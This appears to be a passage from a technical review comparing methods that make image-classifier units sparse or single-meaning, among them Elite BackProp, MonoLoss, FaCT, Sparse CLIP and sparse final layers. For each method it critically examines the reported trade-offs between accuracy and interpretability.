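On the road scenes, Elite BackProp and the low-average penalty produced equally sparse networks, both scoring 0.93 on the Hoyer measure. Elite BackProp needed 12 atoms and its rules were 84% accurate, while the low-average penalty needed 19 atoms and its rules were 79% accurate. Rare activity therefore helped, but so did having the same few channels active for every picture of a category, which a layer's average sparsity does not measure.

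### Whether Elite BackProp really improved accuracy

Elite BackProp beat the standard network by 2.0 points on the road scenes and 2.7 points on the animals. But Kasioumis and colleagues describe the 100 passes of whole-network training as part of applying each method, and they do not state whether the standard network was also trained this way. If it was not, its convolutional layers were never adapted to the new pictures, which would have put it at a disadvantage unrelated to sparsity.

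The results in the table make this a serious possibility. All five methods, including those that hardly changed the network's sparsity, were more accurate than the standard network on both collections. On the animal pictures, k-winners-take-all raised the Hoyer measure only from 0.45 to 0.48, yet accuracy rose by 5.4 points. Such a small change in sparsity is unlikely to have caused such a large gain. Extra training could have caused it, or the methods might have reduced overfitting in some other way, which is plausible with only 3,341 training pictures.

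Comparing the five methods with one another is safer because they all had the same training. On the road scenes, their accuracies were within 0.6 points of one another, so Elite BackProp's extra sparsity did not measurably reduce accuracy. On the animals, Elite BackProp was 2.7 points less accurate than k-winners-take-all and 3.0 points less accurate than Sparseout, but those two networks were far less sparse and needed 48 and 39 atoms instead of 26. This looks like an ordinary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although 3 points is only about 42 test pictures.

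The paper also leaves unclear how sparse the k-winners-take-all network was during training. The network's best setting on the animal images was 0.2, which the paper calls a density ratio in one place and a sparse ratio in another, so it may have kept either 20% or 80% of the activations. The low Hoyer value fits 80% better.

A network can also reduce an activation penalty without making any channel more selective, by shrinking all the activations in the penalised layer and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate. Kasioumis and colleagues recommend penalising those weights to prevent this. They left the weight penalty out of their main experiments to keep the methods comparable, and report that it made no significant difference in preliminary ones.

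Their pictures of individual channels suggest that the penalty changed what some channels respond to. One channel was active for trees, roads and cyclists before the extra training and only for trees afterwards. Another went from traffic signs and trees to traffic signs alone. These two of the 512 channels are examples of the intended effect, so they do not show how common it was.

### Later tests with extracted rules

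Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) tested Elite BackProp independently in *NeSyFOLD*. They also used VGG-16 but replaced everything after the last convolutional layer with extracted rules, which classified the images. They ran each experiment five times on six subsets of Places, each with two to ten types of scene, and on a dataset of 43 types of German traffic signs.

Elite BackProp reduced the average number of conditions in a rule set, counted across all its rules, from 120 to 36. The average accuracy of the rules rose slightly, from 75% to 78%. The reduction was large in every collection. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, for example, the rule set shrank from 26 conditions to 7 while accuracy fell from 92% to 91%. The Elite BackProp networks had 50 more passes of training than the others, so the comparison again favours them, but there is no obvious reason why extra training alone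 would shrink the rule sets by more than two thirds.

The rules were much less accurate when there were more categories and they resembled one another. On ten indoor scenes, including three kinds of office or meeting room, the network was 70% accurate, but the rules were only 42% accurate without Elite BackProp and 44% with it. Compact rules are of limited use as an explanation when they perform so much worse than the network. Reducing each channel's activation to "active" or "inactive" causes much of the drop in accuracy, because the network had learned to use differences in activation strength.

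Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, tried to avoid that loss by training the channels to be nearly binary. They assigned a few channels to each category, 5 or 20 depending on the collection. They then took the size $a_j$ of each channel's map, subtracted a threshold $t_j$ and squeezed the result into the range from 0 to 1:

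$$z_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j-t_j)}}.$$

As the network learned to classify, training also pushed $z_j$ towards 1 for the channels assigned to the picture's category and towards 0 for the others. The threshold was 0.6 times the channel's mean plus 0.7 times its standard deviation.

The best balance came from assigning the channels at random. Average results over the seven collections, from five runs each, were:

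| Training | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Size of rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 90% | 78% | 36 |
| Most active channels assigned at the start | 89% | 86% | 24 |
| Channels assigned at random | 90% | 87% | 17 |
| Random, without subtracting a threshold | 81% | 61% | 12 |
| Random, without training to classify | 26% | 79% | 14 |

With random assignment, the network was at most 1 point less accurate than the Elite BackProp network on every collection, and the rule sets were less than half as large. On the ten indoor scenes, network accuracy fell from 70% to 69%, while rule accuracy rose from 44% to 61%. What the chosen channels had originally responded to did not matter, because training could give them a new role.

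The threshold was essential. The size of a map is never negative, so without subtracting a threshold, $z_j$ cannot fall below 0.5 even if the channel is completely inactive. This made the unwanted channels hard to tell from the wanted ones. Without the threshold, the networks still reached 87% to 96% accuracy with two or three scenes, but they averaged 21% with ten. This seemingly minor choice in the penalty lowered accuracy by almost 50 points, so a poor result with one sparsity method is weak evidence against sparsity in general.

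The last row of the table shows that a network's channels can contain much more information about the categories than its accuracy suggests. Padalkar and colleagues trained these channels with the sparsity target alone. The network's final layers learned nothing and guessed at chance, but rules that used the channels reached 79%. The category labels still guided the training, because they determined which channels should be active. The accuracy of the original final layers may not matter to someone who intends to classify with the rules.

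Rule size measures interpretability only indirectly, and these methods are designed to reduce rule size. A rule with three conditions is easier to read than one with ten, but only if a person can tell what each condition means. In the earlier paper, Padalkar and colleagues partly checked this by labelling channels automatically and inspecting whether a labelled concept was visible in the region that activated the channel. Channels from Elite BackProp matched their labels more often on average, even though their labels contained fewer concepts.

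### MonoScore

The third study trains each unit to respond to one thing and measures its success with a score that requires no labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposed this score, and *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a training penalty under the name MonoScore.

MonoScore measures how similar the pictures that activate a unit are to one another. A separate, fixed network E turns each picture $n$ into a list of numbers $h_n$ of length 1. The similarity of two pictures, $s_{nm}=h_n\cdot h_m$, is 1 when their lists are identical and close to 0 when they have little in common. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, giving $\tilde a_n$. The score is then an average of the similarities, weighted by how strongly both pictures activate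 the unit:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}.$$

Suppose a unit has rescaled activations of 1.0 and 0.8 for two pictures of dogs, 0.1 for a car wheel and 0 for a tree. The similarity is 0.9 between the dogs and 0.2 between either dog and the wheel. The three pairs without the tree have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{0.8\times0.9+0.1\times0.2+0.08\times0.2}{0.8+0.1+0.08}=0.77.$$

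If the wheel's activation were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the score would be 0.43. If a threshold set the wheel's activation to zero, the score would be 0.9. Unlike Network Dissection, MonoScore uses weak activations as well as strong ones, so thresholding a trained network can raise the score without changing what the units have learned.

Pach and colleagues print a formula that divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, a unit that is active for few pictures would score close to 0, however similar the pictures were. But they report scores of up to 1.00 for rarely active units, so they probably used the weighted average as well. In their tests, people choosing the more coherent of two sets of pictures agreed with the score 79% of the time.

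Comparing all pairs is slow. For 50,000 pictures, the calculation took almost 19 minutes. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues avoided the pairs with an algebraic identity:

$$\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}=\frac12\left(\Big\lVert\sum_n\tilde a_nh_n\Big\rVert^2-\sum_n\tilde a_n^2\right).$$

Squaring the sum of the weighted lists counts each pair of pictures twice and each picture paired with itself once. Subtracting the second term removes these self-pairs, and halving the result leaves each pair counted once. The denominator can be computed the same way, so one pass through the pictures is enough. The same calculation then takes 0.9 seconds, so it is practical to repeat at every training step.

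### Training a classifier with MonoLoss

The penalty, MonoLoss, is 1 minus the average MonoScore of the units that are active in the current batch of pictures. Training minimises

$$E=E_0+\lambda\,(1-\overline{\mathrm{MS}}),$$

where $E_0$ is the ordinary classification error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in this formula asks for zeros. A unit can improve its score by responding less to pictures that don't belong with the others, so sparser activity can follow as a side effect.

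Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues started from two pretrained classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called CLIP-ViT-B/32, and trained them further for 90 passes. When they applied the penalty to the existing last layer, the networks overfitted to a fixed subset of pictures that kept the score high. They therefore inserted an extra layer before the final one and applied the penalty there. The units they scored in ResNet-50 are thus combinations of its channels and not the channels themselves. Accuracy with each penalty strength was:

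| Network and images | λ = 0 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.07 | λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.34% | 80.29% | 80.25% | 80.31% | 80.93% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 98.26% | 98.37% | 98.40% | 98.38% | 98.43% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.05% | 88.18% | 88.20% | 88.29% | 88.12% |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 78.45% | 78.50% | 78.34% | 78.50% | 78.52% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.09% | 98.08% | 98.07% | 98.00% | 98.20% |
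| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 88.04% | 88.32% | 88.47% | 88.32% | 88.37% |

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues describe the gains as consistent and emphasise ResNet-50's 0.6-point gain on ImageNet. But that gain appears only at λ = 0.10, the strongest penalty they tested. At the three weaker settings, the network was slightly less accurate than without the penalty. The penalty might help only above a certain strength, but one good result out of four could also be due to chance. The table also doesn't show whether accuracy would have kept rising or started to fall with a stronger penalty.

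The table is better evidence that the penalty did no harm. Of the 24 results with a penalty, 17 are higher than the corresponding result without one, and the largest drop is 0.11 points. Two of the six rows are for ImageNet, where a loss seemed most likely.

### How far the classifier's units changed

There is less evidence on interpretability than on accuracy. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues give no average MonoScore for the classifiers, so there is no overall measure of interpretability to compare with the accuracies. Instead, they rank each network's units by MonoScore and show pictures that activate units of the same rank.

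In one example from ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the unit from the ordinary network was active for 2,837 pictures, including frogs, ships and airplanes. The unit of the same rank in the MonoLoss network was active for 73, and the pictures shown were all horses. These are different units, so the example does not show one unit losing its unrelated responses. Other examples show the same contrast on ImageNet, where the pictures for the ordinary network are a mixture of animals and those for the MonoLoss network are mostly pandas.

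The unit that responds to horses is easier to name, but it is a poor detector of horses. The CIFAR-10 test set contains 1,000 horses, so a unit that is active for 73 pictures responds to at most 7% of them. A person can conclude that a picture probably shows a horse when the unit is active, but learns almost nothing when it is inactive. Missing most of the horses doesn't lower the unit's MonoScore, which depends only on how similar the activating pictures are. A unit can therefore score higher by responding to only a handful of near-identical pictures, much as the networks did when they overfitted without the extra layer.

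MonoScore can change little even when units activate on far fewer pictures. For one pair of units in the transformer, the number of activating pictures fell from 5,170 to 206, but MonoScore rose only from 0.81 to 0.88. For another pair, the number fell from 6,181 to 51 and the score rose from 0.80 to 0.85. MonoScore gives the strongest activations the most weight, so a unit that responds strongly to one thing and faintly to thousands of others already scores well.

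### Results on sparse autoencoders

Most of the measurements in *MonoLoss* come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to reproduce another network's activations from a few active units. An autoencoder gives researchers a more interpretable description of a classifier without changing the classifier.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder on the activations of three vision models. One kind keeps only the largest activations in each batch. With this kind, the penalty raised the average MonoScore on ImageNet from 0.25 to 0.65 for a vision transformer trained with labels. Class purity, the share of a unit's activating pictures that belong to its most common category, rose from 15% to 72%.

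The improvement in MonoScore came with a loss in reconstruction, the share of variation in the original activations that the autoencoder reproduces. In this case, reconstruction fell from 0.787 to 0.763. For the other two models, the same kind of autoencoder lost less than 0.01 or gained slightly, and MonoScore improved less. With a very strong penalty, nearly 40% of the units in autoencoders trained on one of the models ended with a score of zero, so the remaining units were clearer but there were fewer useful units overall.

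None of these figures measures classification accuracy. A reconstruction that loses 2% of the variation may leave every classification unchanged, or it may lose exactly the part that distinguishes two similar categories. The rise in class purity to 72% and the 0.6-point gain on ImageNet should therefore not be treated as results from the same network.

### Whether single-meaning units use up capacity

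Networks may not always be able to make their units more specific without losing accuracy. Giving dogs and car wheels separate units, rather than one shared unit, leaves one fewer unit to represent something else. *MonoQPM* (2026), which splits the features of ResNet-50 and other classifiers into separate concepts, found enough mixed features to suggest that some polysemanticity is always an efficient solution to the training problem.

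*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, describes the relationship between monosemanticity and performance as unsettled. It cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity went together with greater capacity. It also describes experiments on very small networks in which adding units to each layer made the units less polysemantic but required more computation. This suggests that how much performance a network loses by having monosemantic units depends on how many spare units it has.

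The classifiers described above fit that account reasonably well. Kasioumis and colleagues had 512 channels for three or six categories, and Sun and colleagues could limit each CIFAR-10 category to a single channel. The one severe loss of accuracy in their experiments came when 365 categories had to share 512 channels without combining them. Padalkar and colleagues' failure on ten scenes does not fit, but the missing threshold is enough to explain it.

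Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, scored units for clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy. They found that encouraging sparsity with an L1 penalty on the activations of the second-to-last layer improved all their measures of interpretability. *Symbolic rule extraction from attention guided sparse representations in vision transformers* reports that a vision transformer with a layer of sparse concepts followed by extracted rules was 5.14% more accurate than the standard model. Training also included a loss that gives images of the same category similar representations, which can improve accuracy by itself, so the gain can't be credited to sparsity alone.

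### Similarities and differences between the three studies

All three studies changed a single layer near the end of the network, where channels tend to respond to whole objects or large parts of them. The other layers could compensate, as they could with Li and colleagues' single top-k layer, and this probably helped preserve accuracy. Changing a late layer is also reasonable for interpretation, since people trying to understand a decision usually start with the last layer. But the computation that produces those final channels remains as hard to follow as before.

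The studies differ most in how they tested interpretability:

| Study | What changed | Categories | Accuracy against the standard network | Evidence on interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, K of 5 or more | Products counted in each score | 10 and 365 | −0.1 to +0.2 points | Network Dissection scores for all 512 channels |
| Kasioumis and colleagues | Penalty on channels outside a category's elite | 3 and 6 | +2.0 and +2.7, possibly from extra training | Number of channels in extracted rules |
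| Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues | Penalty on units with dissimilar pictures | 10, 100 and 1,000 | −0.1 to +0.6 | Pictures for selected units |

Kasioumis and colleagues trained their networks to use few channels per category and then counted the channels in the rules. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained theirs to raise MonoScore and then used MonoScore to choose which units to compare. Both tests are close to what the training rewarded, so some improvement was to be expected even if people would not find the units much clearer. Sun and colleagues' rule is not close to what their test measures, because Network Dissection compares channels with regions that people had labelled for another purpose. They also measured every channel, at several values of K, in a task with hundreds of categories.

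Their experiment is therefore the best evidence of the three that a classifier's channels can become more interpretable with almost no loss of accuracy. It is also the furthest from thresholding in the usual sense, because the channels stayed as active as training made them and only the final sums were sparse.

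## Classifiers with a sparse code or a sparse final layer built in

Some researchers build sparsity into a classifier by adding a layer that describes each picture with few active units, or a final layer that connects each category to few features. Most of these networks stay within about 3 points of their baselines' accuracy on ImageNet, but the loss depends heavily on whether the rest of the network can adapt. A ResNet-50 with about five features per category lost 14 points when its features stayed fixed, but none after further training.

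### Sparse coding layers

In an ordinary convolutional layer, a filter's activation depends only on how well that filter matches the input. Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, used a layer in which the filters compete. The layer tries to rebuild its input $x$ from few filters, and its output is the list of activations that does this best:

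$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1+\tfrac12\lVert x-A(z)\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $A(z)$ is the sum of the filters, each placed at the positions and scaled by the strengths listed in $z$. Rigamonti and colleagues used the same trade-off between reconstruction error and an L1 penalty of strength λ, but they fixed the filters before training a classifier. Dai and colleagues trained the filters together with the rest of the network to predict the category.

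Suppose a layer has two filters, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (3, 0). An ordinary layer outputs 3 and 2.4, because the filters overlap and both match the input. With λ = 0.1, the sparse code is 2.9 and 0. The first filter accounts for almost all of the input, so activating the second would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. Soft thresholding the ordinary outputs at 0.1 would leave both filters active, at 2.9 and 2.3.

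Finding the exact code takes many steps. Each step compares the rebuilt input with the real one, adjusts the activations to reduce the error and applies soft thresholding. To save time, Dai and colleagues ran only two steps per layer. In the example, two steps give activations of about 1.7 and 1.1, so the second filter is still clearly active.

They replaced either the first convolutional layer or all of them, and trained the standard networks in the same way:

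| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 95.54% | 77.82% | 68.98% |
| ResNet-18, first layer replaced | 95.20% | 78.31% | 69.47% |
| ResNet-18, all layers replaced | 95.18% | 78.16% | 69.37% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 95.57% | 78.39% | 72.83% |
| ResNet-34, first layer replaced | 95.57% | 78.48% | 72.67% |
| ResNet-34, all layers replaced | – | – | 72.54% |

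The differences are at most 0.5 points in either direction and could be due to chance. Running eight steps instead of two, which makes the sparse code more exact, raised the first ResNet-18 variant's accuracy on ImageNet to 69.79%.

However, these layers were not very sparse. In the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, 52% of the new layer's outputs were zero. The ReLU after an ordinary convolution already produces about as many zeros, although Dai and colleagues compare their layer with the convolution's own dense output. Matching accuracy at this level is therefore little evidence of what happens at 80% or 90% sparsity.

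A higher λ did help with noisy pictures. On CIFAR-10 pictures with added Gaussian noise, the standard ResNet-18 was 44.4% accurate and the sparse coding version was 50.6% accurate. Raising λ after training to suit the noise level increased the sparse coding version's accuracy to 64.9%. Rigamonti and colleagues had also found that sparsity helps when there is noise to remove.

There is little evidence on interpretability. Each layer's output can be used to reconstruct its input, so Dai and colleagues reconstructed images from different layers to see what each had retained. Early layers produced detailed images, and later layers produced blurred outlines. These images show what a whole layer preserves, but not what any single unit responds to.

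### Concept layers in B-cos networks

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, measured interpretability much more thoroughly. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into a trained classifier and passed only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers. The classifier's answer then depends entirely on the autoencoder's active units, which they call concepts.

Their classifiers are B-cos networks, which make it possible to trace a score exactly. If a unit's weights $\hat w$ have length 1, its output for an input $x$ is

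$$(\hat w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B-1}.$$

The second factor weakens the response when the input points in a different direction from the weights. With B = 2 and a cosine of 0.5, it halves the output. The network has no biases, so for any one picture its layers together amount to a single weighted sum. Each category's score is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. In one picture of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus" score.

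The autoencoders have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and keep the k largest activations at each position in the image. The original network's weights stay fixed. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained versions with different values of k and plotted ImageNet accuracy against the number of concepts active anywhere in a picture. In a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, more active concepts allowed higher accuracy. Earlier layers needed more active concepts than later ones to reach the same accuracy.

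They used these curves to choose k = 16 for the last block of the two convolutional networks and k = 32 for earlier blocks. In the transformer, they used k = 32 in the last three of its ten blocks and k = 64 in the fourth, where smaller values gave low accuracy. An early layer probably needs a larger k because later layers still have to combine its simple features in many ways.

The chosen versions lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with the original B-cos networks. The figure doesn't include any difference in accuracy between B-cos and standard networks.

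A person would also have to consider more than k concepts, because k limits the number active at each position in a layer's maps. The last maps of a ResNet-50 usually have 7×7 positions, so with k = 16 up to 784 different concepts could be active in one picture, though far fewer are needed to explain 80% of the positive contributions to a score. In the earlier layers, a few concepts were active in every picture, so an observer can't learn anything about a particular picture from their being active. Accuracy fell sharply when Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted these concepts, which they suspect represent an average of the layer's activations.

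Whether a concept responds to the same thing each time was tested with a separate vision network, which described the region that activated the concept in each picture. The score was the similarity between these descriptions minus the similarity for randomly chosen regions. In the last block of ResNet-50, the concepts averaged 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the B-cos network's own channels.

They also asked 38 volunteers to rate randomly chosen concepts and channels from DenseNet-121 on a five-point scale. The volunteers found the concepts much more interpretable than the channels in both early and late layers. The random selection makes this better evidence than hand-picked examples would be. For concepts from late layers, every volunteer's ratings correlated positively with the automatic score.

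### Sparsity during contrastive training

An autoencoder added to a finished network has to reconstruct features that the network learned without a sparsity constraint. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the resulting loss of accuracy by making the features sparse from the start of training.

CLIP is a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers. Its contrastive training makes a picture's list similar to the list for its own caption and different from the lists for other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's list with the lists for short texts that name the categories, and picks the category whose list is closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on labelled examples for the task.

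Zero-shot accuracy is a different measure from the accuracy of a trained classifier, which learns its final weights from labelled pictures. A zero-shot score may fall because the picture features match the category names less well, even if they still contain enough information to classify the pictures. A trained classifier could correct for that by learning new weights. It could also lose accuracy even if the zero-shot score stays the same.

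Qin and colleagues applied ReLU to the model's final list of numbers for each picture and caption, and widened each list from 768 numbers to 55,296. The image encoder was a vision transformer, and they trained on 2.2 billion pairs of pictures and captions. The sparsity depended on a setting that limits how sharply the model separates matching from mismatched pairs. One version had 0.66% of its features active (about 365) and the other had 0.47% (about 260), compared with 768 active features in the dense model.

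| Zero-shot test | Dense | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet-v2 (new photographs) | 71.5% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| ObjectNet (unusual views) | 75.9% | 77.2% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | 67.8% | 71.9% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 67.1% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
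| Average | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |

Qin and colleagues emphasise that the first sparse model's average is 0.5 points higher than the dense model's, but this gain comes entirely from ImageNet-A. Without that test, the sparse model's average is 0.2 points lower, and on ImageNet itself it scores 0.9 points lower. It also found the right caption for a picture less often, 59.9% of the time compared with 62.7% for the dense model.

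The comparison with autoencoders is weaker still. An existing autoencoder from the Prisma toolkit lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, from 68.8% to 67.5%. That is not much more than the 0.9 points Sparse CLIP lost, and the autoencoder was applied to a smaller model with different training data. A fairer test would add an autoencoder to the dense model used as the baseline for Sparse CLIP.

The wider lists also give the image encoder 14% more parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether these contributed to the result. In their smaller experiments, widening the lists improved accuracy only when they also applied ReLU, so extra parameters alone probably do not explain the result. ReLU without widening lowered accuracy.

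In the same experiments, ReLU gave much higher accuracy than a top-k rule or an L1 penalty. Those two methods made the features very sparse as soon as training began, whereas ReLU let sparsity develop gradually. Xiao and colleagues had also gradually lowered the share of active units to 10%.

On ImageNet pictures, the two sparse models scored 0.55 and 0.56 on Clarity, compared with 0.52 for the Prisma autoencoder. Clarity measures how similar the pictures that activate a unit are to each other. Because pictures and captions share the same features, a person can name a feature by looking up the words that activate it most. The published examples include a clear "dog" feature and one that responds to both dog roses and rose hips.

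### Sparse evidence maps for small lesions

Sparsity seems most natural when the evidence occupies little of the picture, as in diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that begins with tiny lesions scattered over the retina. In *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, Donteu Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect the disease in 512×512-pixel photographs.

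They used a BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 in which each position of the last maps depends on only a small patch of the picture, here 33×33 pixels. The researchers applied the final weights before averaging over positions instead of after. This leaves the scores unchanged but gives an evidence map for each category:

$$A_c^{ij}=\sum_d w_{dc}F_d^{ij},\qquad S_c=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}A_c^{ij}.$$

$F_d^{ij}$ is the activation of channel $d$ at position $(i,j)$, and $N$ is the number of positions along each side. An L1 penalty on the evidence maps, added to the training loss, pushes the evidence at most positions towards zero. A clinician can see from the map which patches influenced the score, but not which of the 2,048 channels were responsible. The penalty does not directly make the channels sparse.

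| Measure | ResNet-50 | BagNet | Sparse BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, refer the patient or not | 94.2% | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| Sensitivity (share of cases detected) | 81.0% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, five grades of severity | 86.2% | 86.4% | 85.0% |
| Positive patches that contain a lesion | – | 21.9% | 79.1% |

The last row shows a large improvement for a loss of about 1 point in accuracy, but it is based on only 15 photographs that an ophthalmologist annotated. When she re-examined the few apparent false alarms, she concluded that almost all of them probably contained a lesion. She knew by then that the network had flagged them, which may have influenced her. The measure also ignores missed lesions, so a network that marked one obvious lesion per picture could score 100%.

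The sparse network graded none of the severe cases correctly and graded 95% of them as moderate. Severe cases are rare, so these errors barely affected overall accuracy. Donteu Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the design is unsuited to the larger lesions in advanced disease, but the penalty is the likelier cause. The BagNet without the penalty uses the same small patches, and it graded 52% of severe cases correctly. The penalty adds up the evidence over all positions, so it may discourage the network from using signs that cover a large area.

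### Sparse final layers

Other designs leave the activations alone and limit the weights of the final layer. In a standard ResNet-50, every category's score depends on 2,048 features (the channel averages). Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the trained features fixed and fitted a new final layer with the elastic net penalty on its weights $w$:

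$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1\right).$$

The L1 term sets many weights to exactly zero. The squared term makes it more likely that strongly correlated features enter the layer together. Starting from a λ so high that every weight is zero, the method lowers it step by step and produces a whole series of layers, from empty to dense. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out pictures was within 5% of the best. They also tested how well each layer performed with only the ten largest weights per category:

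| Network and images | Standard layer | Sparse layer | Standard, ten largest | Sparse, ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 61.2% | 60.0% | 29.0% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-50, ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |

On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per category were enough to keep the loss in accuracy below 2 points. A short list of features can mislead people about a standard network, as the last two columns show. When limited to its ten most important features per category, the network reaches only 58.5% accuracy, so much of its decision depends on features that the list leaves out.

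The loss of 5.9 points on the ten kinds of place was avoidable, because keeping only the ten largest weights of the standard layer gave 83.6% accuracy, slightly more than the full layer. The selection rule favoured the sparsest acceptable layer, so the loss partly reflects how much accuracy the researchers were willing to give up.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the network's decisions. They showed online workers five features that the network used for an unnamed category, with each feature's weight and synthetic pictures that strongly activated it. The workers had to choose which of three photographs the network had scored highest for that category. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the standard one, compared with 33% for guessing.

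This experiment used the adversarially trained network, because synthetic pictures from standard networks are often hard to recognise. It also used a different sparse layer from the one in the table. This layer had 57.7% accuracy and about 39 features per category. The improvement in people's predictions therefore came with a loss of 3.6 points of accuracy, not the 1.8 points lost in the standard ResNet-50.

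Both layers drew on the same 2,048 features, so the result does not mean that sparsity made the features clearer. Five features out of 39 can account for a good part of a score, while five out of 2,048 may account for very little, even if a person fully understands all five.

A second experiment, which did use the standard ResNet-50, is more informative about the features. Workers looked at pictures from two categories, all of which strongly activated a feature the categories shared, and judged whether the pictures had a visual pattern in common. They found a pattern in 20% more cases when the feature came from the sparse layer, so the elastic net may select clearer features from those available.

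### Why a sparse final layer is not a threshold

A zero activation removes a feature from every category's score for that picture, whereas a zero weight removes it from only one category's score. Suppose a network has 2,048 features and 1,000 categories, and each category uses five features. Different categories can use different features, so the network can still draw on all 2,048 to compare them. If a threshold left only five features active for a picture, the network would have to score all 1,000 categories from those five, with much less information about the picture.

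A threshold is more flexible in another way. It can leave different features active in each picture, so a dog's face and a dog seen from behind can activate different units. A sparse final layer always uses the same features for "dog". (Sun and colleagues' final layer lies between the two, since it chooses a few products for each category and each picture.)

The position of the sparse layer also matters, because a threshold in an inner layer limits what later layers receive, whereas a sparse final layer comes after all the others. The small losses on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a network with thresholds throughout would be. They do show that explanations can be short without any reduction in the activations.

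### Fixed features and retrained features

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, limited each category to an average of five features and measured the same networks before and after the features adapted. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a standard network with an extra term in the loss that encourages different features to respond to different parts of a picture.
2. Optionally, select 50 of the 2,048 features.
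3. Fit a sparse final layer with the method of Wong and colleagues, and remove the smallest weights until five per category remain on average.
4. Fix the sparse layer and train the rest of the network for another 40 passes.

For ImageNet they skipped the first step and downloaded a trained ResNet-50. The accuracies are averages over five runs, or four for ImageNet:

| Images (categories) | Standard | Five features, fixed | Five features, retrained | Five from a pool of 50, fixed | Five from a pool of 50, retrained |
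|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000) | 76.1% | 62.2% | 76.7% | 44.8% | 72.8% |
| North American birds (555) | 84.4% | 81.0% | 84.0% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| CUB birds (200) | 86.6% | 84.0% | 86.5% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Cars (196) | 93.6% | 92.1% | 93.3% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| Aircraft (100) | 91.4% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 89.8% | 90.1% |

On ImageNet, the network was 13.9 points less accurate than the standard one before retraining and 0.6 points more accurate afterward. The gain may come from the 40 extra passes, which the standard network did not get. On the other four collections, the retrained networks were 0.1 to 0.4 points less accurate than the standard ones, so it is safer to conclude that retrained networks roughly match standard ones than that they improve on them.

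With only 50 features in total, retraining recovered 28 of the 31 points lost on ImageNet. As in Sun and colleagues' networks, categories can share features if their combinations differ, and there are over 2 million ways to choose five features from 50. Fixed features cannot take advantage of this because the original network was not trained to separate categories using so few features. Retraining can change what each feature responds to so that these combinations separate the categories.

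Fixed features reduced accuracy much less on the smaller collections. Those tasks have fewer categories, but the extra term in the first step also helped. On the CUB birds, five fixed features per category gave 84.0% accuracy with that term and 81.8% without it. The ImageNet network was not prepared with this term, which probably made its drop in accuracy with fixed features larger.

The loss with fixed features also depends on how strict the limit is. Wong and colleagues' classifier lost only 1.8 points on ImageNet with 20 to 30 features per category. The autoencoders in FaCT also left the original network's weights fixed and lost less than 3%, but they allowed hundreds of concepts to be active in a picture, so a small loss with fixed features may only reflect a generous limit.

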